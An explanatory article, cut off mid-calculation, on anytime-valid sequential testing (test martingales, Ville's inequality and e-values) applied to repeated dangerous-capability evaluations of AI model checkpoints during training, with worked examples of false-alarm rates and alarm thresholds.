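# Anytime-valid sequential testing of AI models during training

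## Why do repeated tests of a model in training raise false alarms?

Anytime-valid sequential testing is a set of statistical methods for data that arrive gradually. An ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if the analyst fixes the amount of data beforehand and looks at the result once. An anytime-valid test keeps its error rate however often the analyst looks and whenever they stop. This guarantee relies on an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939.

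Developers of large AI models test a model for dangerous capabilities and unsafe behaviour many times while it trains, and each extra test is another chance for an acceptable model to look dangerous by luck. Much of the work on repeated testing comes from medicine, where doctors check the data as it comes in so that they can stop giving patients a treatment already shown to be worse.

### Checkpoints, items and failure rates

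A large language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps and can last for months. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In the later stages, post-training, the developer shapes it into an assistant. From time to time the developer saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Because this copy stays fixed, evaluators can examine it without stopping the training run.

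An evaluation consists of items, which are single questions, tasks or prompts, each scored pass or fail or on a bounded scale. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical example, in which the model receives code with a security flaw and must use the flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. In a safety evaluation, completing this task counts as a failure because it shows that the model has a dangerous capability. The failure rate of a checkpoint is the probability that it behaves unsafely, or shows the dangerous capability, on an item drawn from a declared distribution, such as a random draw from a large pool of tasks.

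A test only estimates a model's failure rate. A model that fails 7 of 100 items would probably fail a different number of another 100. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports scores on a virology test before and after a change in how the company runs it. Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider the shifts meaningful, and some of the movement may come from the new settings rather than chance. A few hundredths can still matter when a score is near a threshold. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one long virology task, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable.

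### What a significance test guarantees

Suppose a developer tolerates a failure rate of at most 5%. The null hypothesis, the claim that evaluators try to reject, is that the checkpoint's failure rate is within this limit. The evaluators test the checkpoint on 100 items and see ten failures. A checkpoint exactly at the limit would fail five on average.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) defines the p-value as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed, if the null hypothesis and the other assumptions behind the analysis were true. For a checkpoint exactly at the limit, the probability of ten or more failures in 100 independent items is 2.8%, and the probability of nine or more is 6.3%. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the checkpoint is within the limit.

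Before the test, the evaluators also choose a level α, which is the largest probability of a false alarm they will accept. A false alarm means rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. With α at 5%, they raise an alarm if they see ten or more failures.

The same rule can also miss a real problem. If the true failure rate is 10%, twice the limit, the rule fails to raise an alarm 45% of the time. Testing more items would make missed alarms less likely, but lowering α would make them more likely because the evaluators would need to see more failures before they acted.

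All these percentages apply to a single test of a fixed-size sample. Patra and Jha write that the 5% error rate no longer holds if the analyst keeps collecting data until the p-value crosses the threshold.

### How often developers test during training

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that three developers' policies typically called for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Several things can trigger a new round of evaluations.

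Anthropic's first safety policy, of September 2023, called for a round of tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power spent on training, adjusted for improvements in method), even in the middle of a run. It also called for a round every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. In its public history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round finished three days late. The company lengthened the three-month interval to six months in October 2024, saying that the shorter one had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

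The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July 2026 sets no interval for tests during training, but it commits the company to a public report on risks every three to six months. Anthropic writes in the September 2026 system card that it still generally evaluates several "snapshots" (checkpoints) throughout training. It then judges the risk from the release candidate together with the trend leading up to it. The snapshots also come from different kinds of training. For some of the biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier version without the usual safety training, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is.

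An earlier result can also trigger more testing. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records a case in which a model reached its alert threshold for help with cyberattacks and was then evaluated more often. That is a sensible reaction, but a result that was high by chance also leads to more tests, and if nobody corrects for them, more tests lead to more high results. The number of tests also depends on the data, so evaluators can't specify it in advance.

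Anthropic's current policy contains no correction for repeated looks, and the system card's passages on how the company assesses risk do not mention one.

Anthropic's published process weighs expert judgement, trials with human participants and the trend across snapshots. It is not a significance test at a stated level, so it would be unfair to describe it as running a 5% test twenty times and believing each result. But repeated testing can cause false alarms even without p-values. Under any rule where someone acts when a score passes a threshold, each check is another opportunity for the score to pass it by chance. The arithmetic below shows how large this effect is in the cases where it can be calculated.

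### Separate tests of successive checkpoints

Take twenty checkpoints, each exactly at the tolerated limit, and give each one its own fresh sample of items. Each test has a 5% probability of a false alarm, hence a 95% probability of staying quiet. If the tests are independent, the probability that all twenty stay quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

The probability of at least one false alarm across 20 tests is therefore 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. It first exceeds 50% at the fourteenth test. The statistics tutorial *Experimentwise Error Rate* works through the example of five tests, for which the probability is 22.6%.

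Real tests often have a false-alarm probability a little below their nominal level. Failures come in whole numbers, so the rule of ten failures in 100 has a false-alarm probability of 2.8%, while a threshold of nine would exceed 5%. Twenty tests with the ten-failure rule give at least one false alarm with probability 44%. Checkpoints well below the limit would produce even fewer false alarms. The 64% figure applies when every test has the full 5% false-alarm probability and every checkpoint is at the limit of what the developer tolerates.

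The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If every checkpoint answers the same questions, a set of items that happens to be hard or easy affects all the results together, and the formula no longer applies. Even then, the probability of at least one false alarm is at most the sum of the tests' separate false-alarm probabilities. This cruder bound is 25% for five tests at 5%, close to the exact figure for independent tests, but for twenty tests it is 100%, which is uninformative.

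### Repeated looks at one growing sample

Evaluators may also keep testing one checkpoint, adding items to the sample and recalculating the p-value each time. This raises the false alarm rate less, because successive looks share most of their data. If the first look covers m items and the second covers n, including the first m, the correlation between the two test statistics is √(m/n). For looks at 100 and 110 items, the correlation is 0.95, so the second look adds only a small chance of error.

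Peter Armitage, Klim McPherson and B. C. Rowe quantified this problem in their 1969 paper, *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*. Their pass/fail case is in effect a series of fair coin tosses, with a two-sided test of the coin's fairness after every toss, as Statistics in Seattle explains in *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014). Testing stops at the first significant result or at a maximum number of tosses.

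A reader can check the figure for ten tosses by hand. The test rejects when a result at least as lopsided as the observed one, in the same direction, has a probability of 2.5% or less.

- Nothing can happen in the first five tosses, since even five heads in a row have a probability of 3.1%.
- At the sixth toss the test rejects if all six results are equal. That covers 2 of the 64 possible sequences, or 3.1%.
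- At the ninth toss it also rejects if one result out of nine differs from the rest. In the new cases the odd result fell among the first six tosses, since otherwise the test would have rejected already. That makes 12 of 512 sequences, or 2.3%.
- The seventh, eighth and tenth tosses add nothing.

The sum is 5.5%. No single look has a false-alarm probability above 4%, and yet the ten together have already passed the nominal 5%.

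The table compares the 1969 figures for growing samples, as reproduced in Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*, with the results of the formula for independent tests. Each test has a nominal level of 5%.

| Number of looks | Separate samples | One growing sample, pass/fail | One growing sample, normally distributed measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
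| 10 | 40% | 5.5% | 19.4% |
| 20 | 64% | 10.7% | 24.8% |
| 50 | 92% | 17.1% | 32.0% |
| 100 | 99% | 22.7% | 37.4% |

The pass/fail column is lower because a small sample has so few possible outcomes that most early looks cannot reject the null hypothesis at all. The last column is the better guide for an evaluator who looks after each batch of a few dozen items or more, provided that failures are not too rare. The count of failures is then approximately normally distributed. The textbook chapter *Sequential methods and trial protocols* reports a simulation of 10,000 trials of a treatment with no effect, with ten looks per trial, one after every 30 patients. A false positive occurred in 19% of the trials. Spacing the looks out did not help because, with equal batches, the false positive rate depends mainly on the number of looks.

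Other calculations give similar false alarm rates. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) cites a rate of nearly 20% for ten looks, from McPherson's 1974 note for doctors. Patra and Jha found a rate of 37.6% for 100 looks in a simulated study with two groups.

Switching to Bayesian statistics does not by itself prevent false alarms from repeated testing. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated trials with 20 looks at the data and a target false positive rate of 2.5%. Both repeated p-value tests and a Bayesian rule that stopped the trial once the calculated probability of a benefit passed 97.5% gave false positives in 13 to 15% of trials.

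A stricter threshold limits false alarms only for a while. In the simulation by Statistics in Seattle, coin tossers who tested at a nominal 1% level had a false-alarm probability of 5.6% after 100 tosses and 6.6% after 150, and it was still rising.

### Why endless looks make rejection certain

It goes on rising all the way to 100%. Let S_n be the number of failures in the first n items and θ₀ the tolerated limit, and suppose that the true failure rate equals θ₀. For a reasonably large sample, the usual test compares a critical value with the standardised excess of failures:

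Z_n = (S_n − nθ₀) / √(nθ₀(1 − θ₀))

At a single look, Z_n roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so it exceeds 1.645, the critical value for a one-sided test at the 5% level, about 5% of the time.

Suppose an evaluator looks only at 100 items, 10,000, a million and so on, with each sample a hundred times the last. At each look, the old items make up 1% of the data, so the correlation with the previous look is only 0.1. Each look is therefore close to a fresh test with its own 5% chance of a false alarm, as with the separate checkpoints. The probability of never raising an alarm shrinks towards zero as the looks continue. An evaluator who also looks at all the sample sizes in between will raise at least as many alarms.

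By the law of the iterated logarithm, the highest peaks of Z_n grow like √(2 ln ln n) with probability one, where ln is the natural logarithm. This quantity grows without limit, so Z_n will eventually pass any fixed critical value, whether 1.645 or 10. But the growth is extremely slow, reaching only about 2.3 at a million items and 2.5 at a billion. For evaluators who look tens or hundreds of times, the table is more useful than this limit.

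Repeated testing is certain to raise a false alarm eventually only if the true failure rate is exactly at the limit. If the true rate is 4% and the limit is 5%, the expected shortfall of failures grows in proportion to n, while the random variation grows only in proportion to √n, so Z_n eventually drifts downwards and stays low. False alarms can still happen, mostly at early looks, but the probability of ever getting one stays below one.

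### What false and missed alarms cost

The consequences of an alarm depend on the developer's policy. METR found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment if safeguards were insufficient. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. The current policy is looser. Anthropic firmly promises to delay only in particular situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, and may still choose to pause in others. Under either version, a false alarm can needlessly delay an expensive training run or take evaluators away from more useful work.

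A less visible harm of false alarms is that people stop heeding them. Gekker and colleagues warn that an overly strict evaluation may restrict a model needlessly and lose people's trust by the time a real risk appears. The share of alarms that are false depends partly on how common real problems are. In an example from the textbook chapter *Error control*, half of all null hypotheses are true, the level is 5%, and the test detects 80% of real effects, so about one positive result in 17 is false. Dangerous checkpoints may be much rarer than real effects are in that example, and a larger share of alarms would then be false.

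Suppose that ten of a hundred training runs exceed the limit and the other ninety sit exactly at it, which is acceptable. Testing each run once, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% detection rate, gives about eight true alarms and four or five false ones. Testing each run twenty separate times gives false alarms on about 58 of the ninety acceptable runs. Even if the repeated tests catch all ten runs over the limit, about 85% of the runs that raise an alarm are acceptable, so a manager who learned to discount these alarms would usually be right.

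A missed alarm can do far more harm than a false one. The developer may train the model further, use it internally or release it without the safeguards its capabilities require. Gekker and colleagues note that failing to identify a dangerous capability at a critical level can lead to decisions that seriously affect risk.

Making every test stricter reduces false alarms, but the tests then miss more real problems. To hold the total chance of a false alarm across twenty tests to 5% by the crude bound, evaluators would have to run each test at 0.25%. In the example with 100 items, an alarm would then require thirteen failures instead of ten. For a checkpoint with twice the tolerated failure rate, the chance that a given test raises the alarm would fall from 55% to 20%.

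## What does a test martingale guarantee, and why?

A test martingale is a running score that starts at 1. If the checkpoint is within the tolerated limit, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, even if the testing never ends. Evaluators can therefore check the score after every item and raise an alarm when it reaches 20, without planning the number of checks in advance. Running each test at 0.25%, by contrast, keeps the total chance of a false alarm within 5% only if the evaluators know in advance that they will run twenty tests.

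### An evaluator's log

In an example with the same 5% limit on the failure rate, evaluators test one checkpoint on randomly drawn items. They start the score at 1, double it after every failure and multiply it by 18/19 after every pass.

These factors make the score equal to the wealth of a bettor who starts with 1 and stakes one nineteenth of their current wealth on each item being a failure. The odds are 19 to 1, which are fair for an event with a probability of 5%. Other stakes would also be valid, but the choice affects how quickly the wealth grows when the model is unsafe.

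| Item | Result | Failures so far | Wealth | Highest wealth so far | 1 / highest wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | pass | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | fail | 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 0.56 |
| 4 | pass | 1 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 0.56 |
| 5 | fail | 2 | 3.40 | 3.40 | 0.29 |
| 6 | pass | 2 | 3.22 | 3.40 | 0.29 |

A filtration, written F_0, F_1, F_2 and so on, describes how such a log grows. F_0 is what the evaluators know before the first result, such as the limit and the factors, and F_3 is everything they know after the third. Formally, each F_t is the collection of events for which the record at time t is always enough to tell whether they happened. For example, F_3 includes "at least one failure among the first three items" but not "at least one failure among the first ten", because if the first three items pass, a later one could still fail.

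A quantity is adapted if the record at time t determines its value at time t, as it does for every column of the table. It is predictable if the record at time t − 1 already determines its value at time t. The stake on item 4 is predictable because it is one nineteenth of the wealth after item 3, but the result of item 4 is not. Stakes have to be predictable because a bettor who could set them after seeing the result would always win.

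A stopping time is a rule for stopping that uses only the record up to the present. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) explains that we know at each time whether to stop or keep going. "Stop after 100 items", "stop at the third failure" and "stop when the wealth reaches 20" are all stopping times. "Stop at the last failure among the first 100 items" is not, because after a failure on item 60 the evaluators don't know whether another will follow. The evaluators don't have to announce their rule. A budget cut can also end the testing, provided that it is part of the record and gives no information about the items still to come.

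### Martingales and supermartingales

The conditional expectation E[M_t | F_{t−1}] is the average of M_t over everything that could happen next, given the record so far. After item 5 the wealth is 3.40. For a checkpoint exactly at the limit, the next item takes it to 6.80 with probability 5% and to 3.22 with probability 95%, so the average is

0.05 × 6.80 + 0.95 × 3.22 ≈ 3.40

The expected next value equals the present value. A process with this property at every step is a martingale:

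E[M_t | F_{t−1}] = M_{t−1}

A test martingale is a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative.

If the true failure rate is 4%, the average factor is 0.04 × 2 + 0.96 × 18/19, or about 0.99, so the wealth shrinks by about 1% per item on average. A process whose expected next value is at most its present value is called a supermartingale. The null hypothesis allows every failure rate up to 5%, so the wealth in the log is a test supermartingale under the null hypothesis as a whole. If a checkpoint fails 10% of items, the average factor is about 1.05 and the wealth tends to grow.

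This works even if the items are not independent, as long as the probability of failure on the next item, given the record, never exceeds 5%. The record must include everything that influences the stakes. If the evaluators read the next item before choosing a stake, they may see that it is unusually hard and that even an acceptable checkpoint would fail it 30% of the time. By staking more on such items at 19 to 1, they could make money even though the null hypothesis is true.

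### Why a clever stopping rule cannot beat a fair bet

Let τ be a stopping time that never comes later than some fixed item N. By the optional stopping theorem, a test martingale has E[M_τ] = 1, and a test supermartingale has E[M_τ] ≤ 1. The evaluators therefore cannot raise the expected wealth above its starting value by choosing when to stop.

The proof writes the wealth at stopping as the starting wealth plus all the changes up to that point:

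M_τ = M_0 + Σ (M_t − M_{t−1}) · 1{τ ≥ t}, summed over t = 1, …, N

The indicator 1{τ ≥ t} equals 1 if the evaluators are still testing when item t arrives, and 0 if they have stopped. The record before item t determines this value, so the indicator is predictable. Given that record, each term is either zero or a step of the process, which has expectation zero for a martingale and at most zero for a supermartingale. Summing these expectations gives the theorem.

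The time limit N matters because of an old casino system, in which a gambler doubles the stake after every loss until the first win. The gambler finishes one unit ahead with probability one, even though every bet is fair. The system needs unlimited time and unlimited credit. A test martingale rules out unlimited credit because its wealth can never fall below zero. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) note in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* that, for nonnegative supermartingales, E[M_τ] ≤ 1 holds even for stopping times with no upper limit.

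Without a time limit, expected wealth at stopping can be less than the starting wealth of 1. For example, someone who bets everything on each toss of a fair coin and stops only when ruined is certain to end with nothing, so their expected wealth at stopping is 0. The bound on false alarms still holds, because it requires only that expected wealth at stopping be at most 1, and this is always true.

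### From Markov's inequality to Ville's

Take one fixed time, such as item 100. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected wealth at that time is at most 1, so the wealth is 20 or more with probability at most 5%. A larger probability would by itself push the expectation above 1. This is Markov's inequality:

P(M_t ≥ 1/α) ≤ α for one fixed t

Adding up these bounds for twenty fixed times would again give a useless 100%. Ville's inequality gives the same α for all times together:

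P(M_t ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α

The proof applies optional stopping to one particular rule.

1. Let T be the first item at which the wealth reaches 1/α, and choose a horizon N. The evaluators stop at T or at item N, whichever comes first. Call this stopping time τ.
2. Since τ is never later than N, optional stopping gives E[M_τ] ≤ 1.
3. If the wealth reached 1/α by item N, then M_τ is at least 1/α. If not, M_τ is at least 0. Hence E[M_τ] ≥ (1/α) · P(T ≤ N).
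4. Combining the two inequalities gives P(T ≤ N) ≤ α.
5. The bound is the same for every N. As N grows, P(T ≤ N) rises towards the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α, so that probability is also at most α.

Step 3 applies Markov's inequality to the wealth when the evaluators stop. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates this with fair bets. The chance of doubling one's money in a single fair bet is at most 50%, and so is the chance of ever doubling it in a sequence of fair bets.

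If an ordinary test is repeated without end on a checkpoint whose failure rate is exactly at the limit, it is certain to raise a false alarm. The bettor must risk capital for each new chance of a false alarm, and losing bets leave less capital for later ones. In the example, if a checkpoint fails exactly 25 of 500 items, as the limit predicts, the wealth falls to about 0.0002. It would then take about seventeen failures in a row to raise the wealth to 20.

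The true probability of a false alarm is usually below α because steps 2 and 3 discard terms. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) keeps these terms and turns the inequality into an equation. The terms measure how far the wealth jumps past the threshold, how much a supermartingale loses on average, and how much wealth remains on paths that have not crossed.

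The 5% limit applies to the probability of a false alarm calculated at the start of testing. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues also give a version of the inequality that applies from a later point in testing. Once the wealth has reached 10, it only needs to double to raise an alarm, so the probability of a false alarm from then on can be as high as 50%. The 5% guarantee still holds because the wealth has at most a 10% chance of reaching 10 when the checkpoint is acceptable.

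### Wealth as evidence

The bettor's wealth is evidence even below the alarm threshold. If someone bets against a hypothesis at the odds it implies and multiplies their money many times over, others have a reason to doubt the hypothesis. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues treat the wealth itself as the measure of evidence, with no threshold needed. A wealth of 8 means the bettor has multiplied the starting capital by eight. The odds that the checkpoint is unsafe rather than safe also depend on how plausible each possibility was beforehand, so a wealth of 8 does not mean the checkpoint is eight times more likely to be unsafe than safe.

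The table lists several related terms from this literature and the condition each must satisfy under the null hypothesis, with an example from the evaluator's log.

| Term | Requirement if the null hypothesis is true | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test martingale | Nonnegative, starts at 1, expected next value equals the present value | The wealth, if the null hypothesis is a failure rate of exactly 5% |
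| Test supermartingale | The same, but the expected next value is at most the present value | The wealth, if the null hypothesis allows any rate up to 5% |
| E-value | A single nonnegative number with expectation at most 1 | The wealth after exactly 100 items |
| E-process | Nonnegative, and an e-value at every stopping time | A display that shows 0 until item 100 and the wealth from then on |
| Anytime-valid p-value | For every u between 0 and 1, the probability that it is ever u or less is at most u | 1 divided by the highest wealth so far |

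Every test martingale and test supermartingale is an e-process, by optional stopping. But some e-processes are not supermartingales, and the display in the table is an example. It jumps from 0 to a positive number at item 100, so just before item 100 its expected next value is higher than its current value, which rules out a supermartingale. It is still an e-process because it never exceeds the wealth, so its expectation at any stopping time is at most 1. It obeys Ville's inequality for the same reason.

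This extra generality matters for some null hypotheses that cover many probability distributions. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (Ruf, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) mentions the hypothesis of exchangeability, under which all orderings of the same results are equally likely. With the full record, no test supermartingale for this hypothesis can grow, but useful e-processes exist. An e-process can come from many bettors who each bet against one distribution in the null hypothesis. Its value is the lowest wealth among them, so it becomes large only when the data discredit all the distributions.

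Definitions of "e-process" vary. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) defines it as a nonnegative supermartingale, which would exclude the display in the table.

### Why the highest wealth overstates the evidence

In the log, the wealth falls from 3.40 after item 5 to 3.22 after item 6. Evaluators who see this fall and then report the higher figure are using the rule "stop at the peak", which is not a stopping time because nobody can recognise a peak until they have seen what follows.

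A single fair coin toss shows the consequence. A bettor starts with 1 and goes double or nothing, so the final wealth is 2 or 0, with expectation 1. The highest wealth along the way is 2 after a win and 1 after a loss, because the bettor held 1 at the start. Its expectation is

0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

The maximum is therefore not an e-value, and the exaggeration grows with the number of rounds. If the bettor goes double or nothing up to n times, the expected maximum is 1 + n/2, which is 11 for n = 20, while the expected final wealth remains 1.

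The reciprocal of the maximum wealth is still a valid p-value. In the single toss it equals 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, so the chance that it is u or less never exceeds u. The general case follows from Ville's inequality, because the reciprocal is at most u exactly when the wealth has reached 1/u at some point.

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues explain that if the probability of an error is at most α at every stopping time, it is also at most α at any time chosen afterwards with full hindsight. A bound on an expectation at every stopping time may not hold at a time chosen this way, such as when the wealth peaked. An alarm raised when the wealth reaches 20 therefore remains valid if the wealth later falls to 5, but an evaluator who continues betting has only 5 to bet with.

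Evaluators can also shrink the peak until it is a valid measure of evidence again. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2011) describes which ways of shrinking it work. One is to take half its square root, which turns a peak of 20 into about 2.2. A peak would have to reach 1,600 to count as 20.

### Stopping is not the same as redesigning

In *Two ways game-theoretic probability can improve data analysis*, the statistician Glenn Shafer (2023) warns that Ville's inequality lets researchers stop an experiment at any time but doesn't let them change anything they like, and admits that he has made this mistake too. Optional stopping means ending an experiment before its planned continuation is complete, while optional continuation means looking at the results and then deciding what to do next, which may be an experiment nobody had thought of before.

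Suppose the wealth is 8 after 300 items, and the evaluators then decide to write a new set of items on a related skill. Ville's inequality applies to one probability distribution for the whole sequence of results and one martingale chosen in advance. Neither exists here, because nobody knows which items the team would have written if the wealth had been 0.5 instead.

Shafer allows the team to continue under a separate principle about betting. Successive bets count against a forecaster in proportion to the final capital, provided that the bettor never risks more than the initial stake. The evaluators may therefore design the new items, as long as they set fair odds before seeing the answers and bet only their current wealth of 8. They may not add capital after losses or report an earlier peak instead of the final capital. If the wealth then reaches 20, it discredits the combined claim that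 the model was within the limit on both the old and new items, but it does not show which part of the claim is wrong.

This principle is less familiar than a bound on error probabilities, and Shafer presents it as a starting point rather than deriving it. A simpler option for evaluators who want the stated 5% in the ordinary sense is to fix the rules for choosing items and stakes before they begin. These rules can make later choices depend on earlier results.

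### From Ville's thesis to e-values

In the nineteenth century, "martingale" meant a gambler's strategy. Ruf and colleagues write that Ville applied the word to the gambler's wealth instead. In his 1939 thesis on infinite sequences of fair coin tosses, he proved that an event has probability zero exactly when some bettor who starts with 1 and never risks more than they have becomes infinitely rich if the event happens. The thesis also contains the inequality, which Ville called the theorem of gamblers' ruin. The mathematician Joseph Doob read the thesis, credited Ville with the inequality and made martingales a standard tool of probability theory.

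Abraham Wald developed sequential testing in the 1940s. His test compares two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data, and this ratio is a test martingale under the null hypothesis. The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives an example with a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time. The best test with a fixed sample needs 280 tosses to keep both error rates at 5%. A cautious version of Wald's test needs about 140 on average, whichever hypothesis is true. But Wald's method requires the analyst to choose a stopping rule in advance, and it can end by accepting the null hypothesis.

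Herbert Robbins and his colleagues dropped that commitment. In the late 1960s, he and Donald Darling introduced confidence sequences, which are intervals that are valid at all times simultaneously. They also studied tests that never accept the null hypothesis and may run forever. According to Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, these ideas remained a niche topic in statistics until about 2017.

The idea of reading a martingale as evidence survived mostly outside statistics, in the mathematical study of random sequences. In a 2001 book, Shafer and Vladimir Vovk built a theory of probability on betting games in which one player announces probabilities, a second bets against them and a third reveals the outcomes. Shafer and Vovk's 2011 paper with two colleagues brought test martingales to statisticians. After 2017, several groups found general ways to test null hypotheses that cover many distributions,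 and interest grew quickly. The name "e-process" dates from this period.

### Why no better method can avoid martingales

Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues proved that no anytime-valid test unrelated to betting can improve on the betting-based tests by detecting more problems with the same guarantee. They call a method inadmissible if another method with the same guarantee is never worse and sometimes better, and admissible otherwise. For a null hypothesis with a single distribution, an e-process is admissible if and only if it is a nonnegative martingale with an expected initial value of 1. For a null hypothesis with many distributions, and under a mild technical condition, every admissible e-process is the minimum of such martingales, one for each distribution.

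Any alarm rule with a total false-alarm probability of exactly α is a threshold on a test martingale, even if it wasn't designed as one. After each item, the rule has some probability of ever raising an alarm, given the record so far and assuming that the null hypothesis is true. Dividing this probability by α gives the martingale. It starts at 1, is never negative and has no predictable drift, because the probability already takes account of all the information so far. When the rule raises its alarm, the probability becomes 1 and the martingale equals 1/α. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) uses the same structure for tests whose output can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

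Admissible anytime-valid p-values are max-martingales, a variant of martingales that uses the smallest bound that future values are certain not to exceed, instead of their expected value.

The wealth in the evaluator's log is only a supermartingale for the null hypothesis as a whole, since it shrinks on average when the failure rate is below 5%. It is still admissible because it is a martingale at exactly 5%, where any process that improved on it would break the guarantee. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues make this argument for normally distributed data, and it also applies to passes and failures. The alarm at 20 could still be improved slightly, because the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

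Admissibility alone does not make a test useful. A bettor who never stakes anything keeps a wealth of 1 forever. This constant wealth is a nonnegative martingale and therefore admissible, but it never raises an alarm about any model.

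## How is such a test built for a failure rate?

Building a useful test mainly means choosing the stakes. Suppose a developer tolerates a failure rate of at most 2% and most wants to catch checkpoints that fail about 6% of items. The null hypothesis is then "the failure rate is at most 2%", and the target alternative is 6%. As before, α is 0.05 and the alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 20.

### From two failure rates to two factors

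After each item, the evaluators multiply the wealth by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result at the alternative divided by its probability at the limit:

- failure: 0.06 / 0.02 = 3
- pass: 0.94 / 0.98 ≈ 0.959

In betting terms, this means staking about 4.1% of current wealth on each item being a failure, at odds of 49 to 1, which are fair if the probability of failure is 2%.

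If the true failure rate is θ, the expected factor is

3θ + 0.959(1 − θ) ≈ 0.959 + 2.041θ

This equals 1 at a rate of 2%, 0.980 at 1% and 0.959 at zero. The wealth is therefore a test martingale if the rate is exactly 2% and a test supermartingale at every rate the null hypothesis allows, so Ville's inequality applies.

The 2% in the denominators must be the limit itself. If an evaluator instead used 1%, expecting a good model to fail that often, the factors would be 0.06/0.01 = 6 and 0.94/0.99 ≈ 0.949. A checkpoint that fails 2% of items is acceptable, but its expected factor would then be 1.05, so the guarantee would no longer hold. Averaging over several acceptable rates, as a Bayesian might, has the same weakness. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, the resulting Bayes factor is an e-value if the true rate is drawn from the analyst's prior, which is hard to justify to anyone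 else. The book also proves that, in one-sided problems like this one, the ratio against the boundary (here 2%) has the largest expected logarithm of any valid e-value when the alternative is true.

### What the guarantee assumes

As in the earlier log, the probability that an acceptable checkpoint fails the next item, given the record so far, must never exceed the limit. In the simplest case, the following assumptions ensure this.

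1. The checkpoint stays fixed, and so do its prompts, tools and sampling settings.
2. The evaluators draw each item at random from the declared distribution, independently of the other items.
3. The items are fresh. Nobody has used them to train the model, to select this checkpoint or to choose the stakes.
4. Earlier results do not influence which item comes next.
5. Every item gets a correct score, and every score enters the calculation in the order of testing.
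6. The evaluators fix the limit, α and the staking rule before the first result, and the rule uses only the record.
7. This is the only test. Nobody runs several and reports the one with the highest wealth.

The scores need not be fully independent. *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) allows their distribution to change from item to item, even in response to the bets, as long as each score has the same expected value given the earlier ones. But the calculations below of how soon an alarm comes assume independent items with a constant failure rate.

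Drawing without replacement from a small pool breaks the condition. If 10 of 500 items are failures, the failure rate starts at 2%, but if the first 120 items drawn all pass, the rate among the remaining 380 rises to 2.6%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas handle this case by adjusting the odds after every draw.

### When the alarm sounds

With k failures in n items, the wealth is

3^k × (0.94/0.98)^(n − k)

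After 120 items, the wealth is about 19.7 with 7 failures, just short of an alarm, and about 62 with 8 failures. The order of the results does not affect these values, but it can affect whether the alarm is raised. If all 7 failures came within the first 119 items, the wealth at item 119 was at least 20.6, so an evaluator who checked after every item has already raised the alarm, while one who checks only at item 120 sees 19.7 and does not raise it.

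For each number of failures, the table gives the last item at which reaching that number still triggers the alarm. The other columns give the probability of an alarm by that item for a checkpoint exactly at the limit and for one at the target alternative.

| Failures | Latest item | Alarm by then, true rate 2% | Alarm by then, true rate 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 4 | 37 | 0.7% | 18% |
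| 5 | 64 | 1.3% | 36% |
| 6 | 92 | 1.8% | 52% |
| 7 | 119 | 2.2% | 63% |
| 8 | 147 | 2.5% | 72% |
| 9 | 174 | 2.7% | 78% |

One or two failures can never trigger the alarm, since two failures in a row give a wealth of only 9. If testing never ends, the probability of a false alarm rises to about 3.5% when the true failure rate is exactly 2%. This is below 5% because the wealth jumps past the threshold instead of landing exactly on it.

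An evaluator with a budget of 120 items has a 63% chance of catching a checkpoint that fails 6% of the time.

### How fast the wealth grows

Because the wealth is a product, its logarithm is a sum, and the law of large numbers describes how that sum behaves. The natural logarithm of the wealth rises by 1.0986 after a failure and falls by 0.0417 after a pass. At a true rate of 6%, its average change per item is

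0.06 × 1.0986 − 0.94 × 0.0417 ≈ 0.0267

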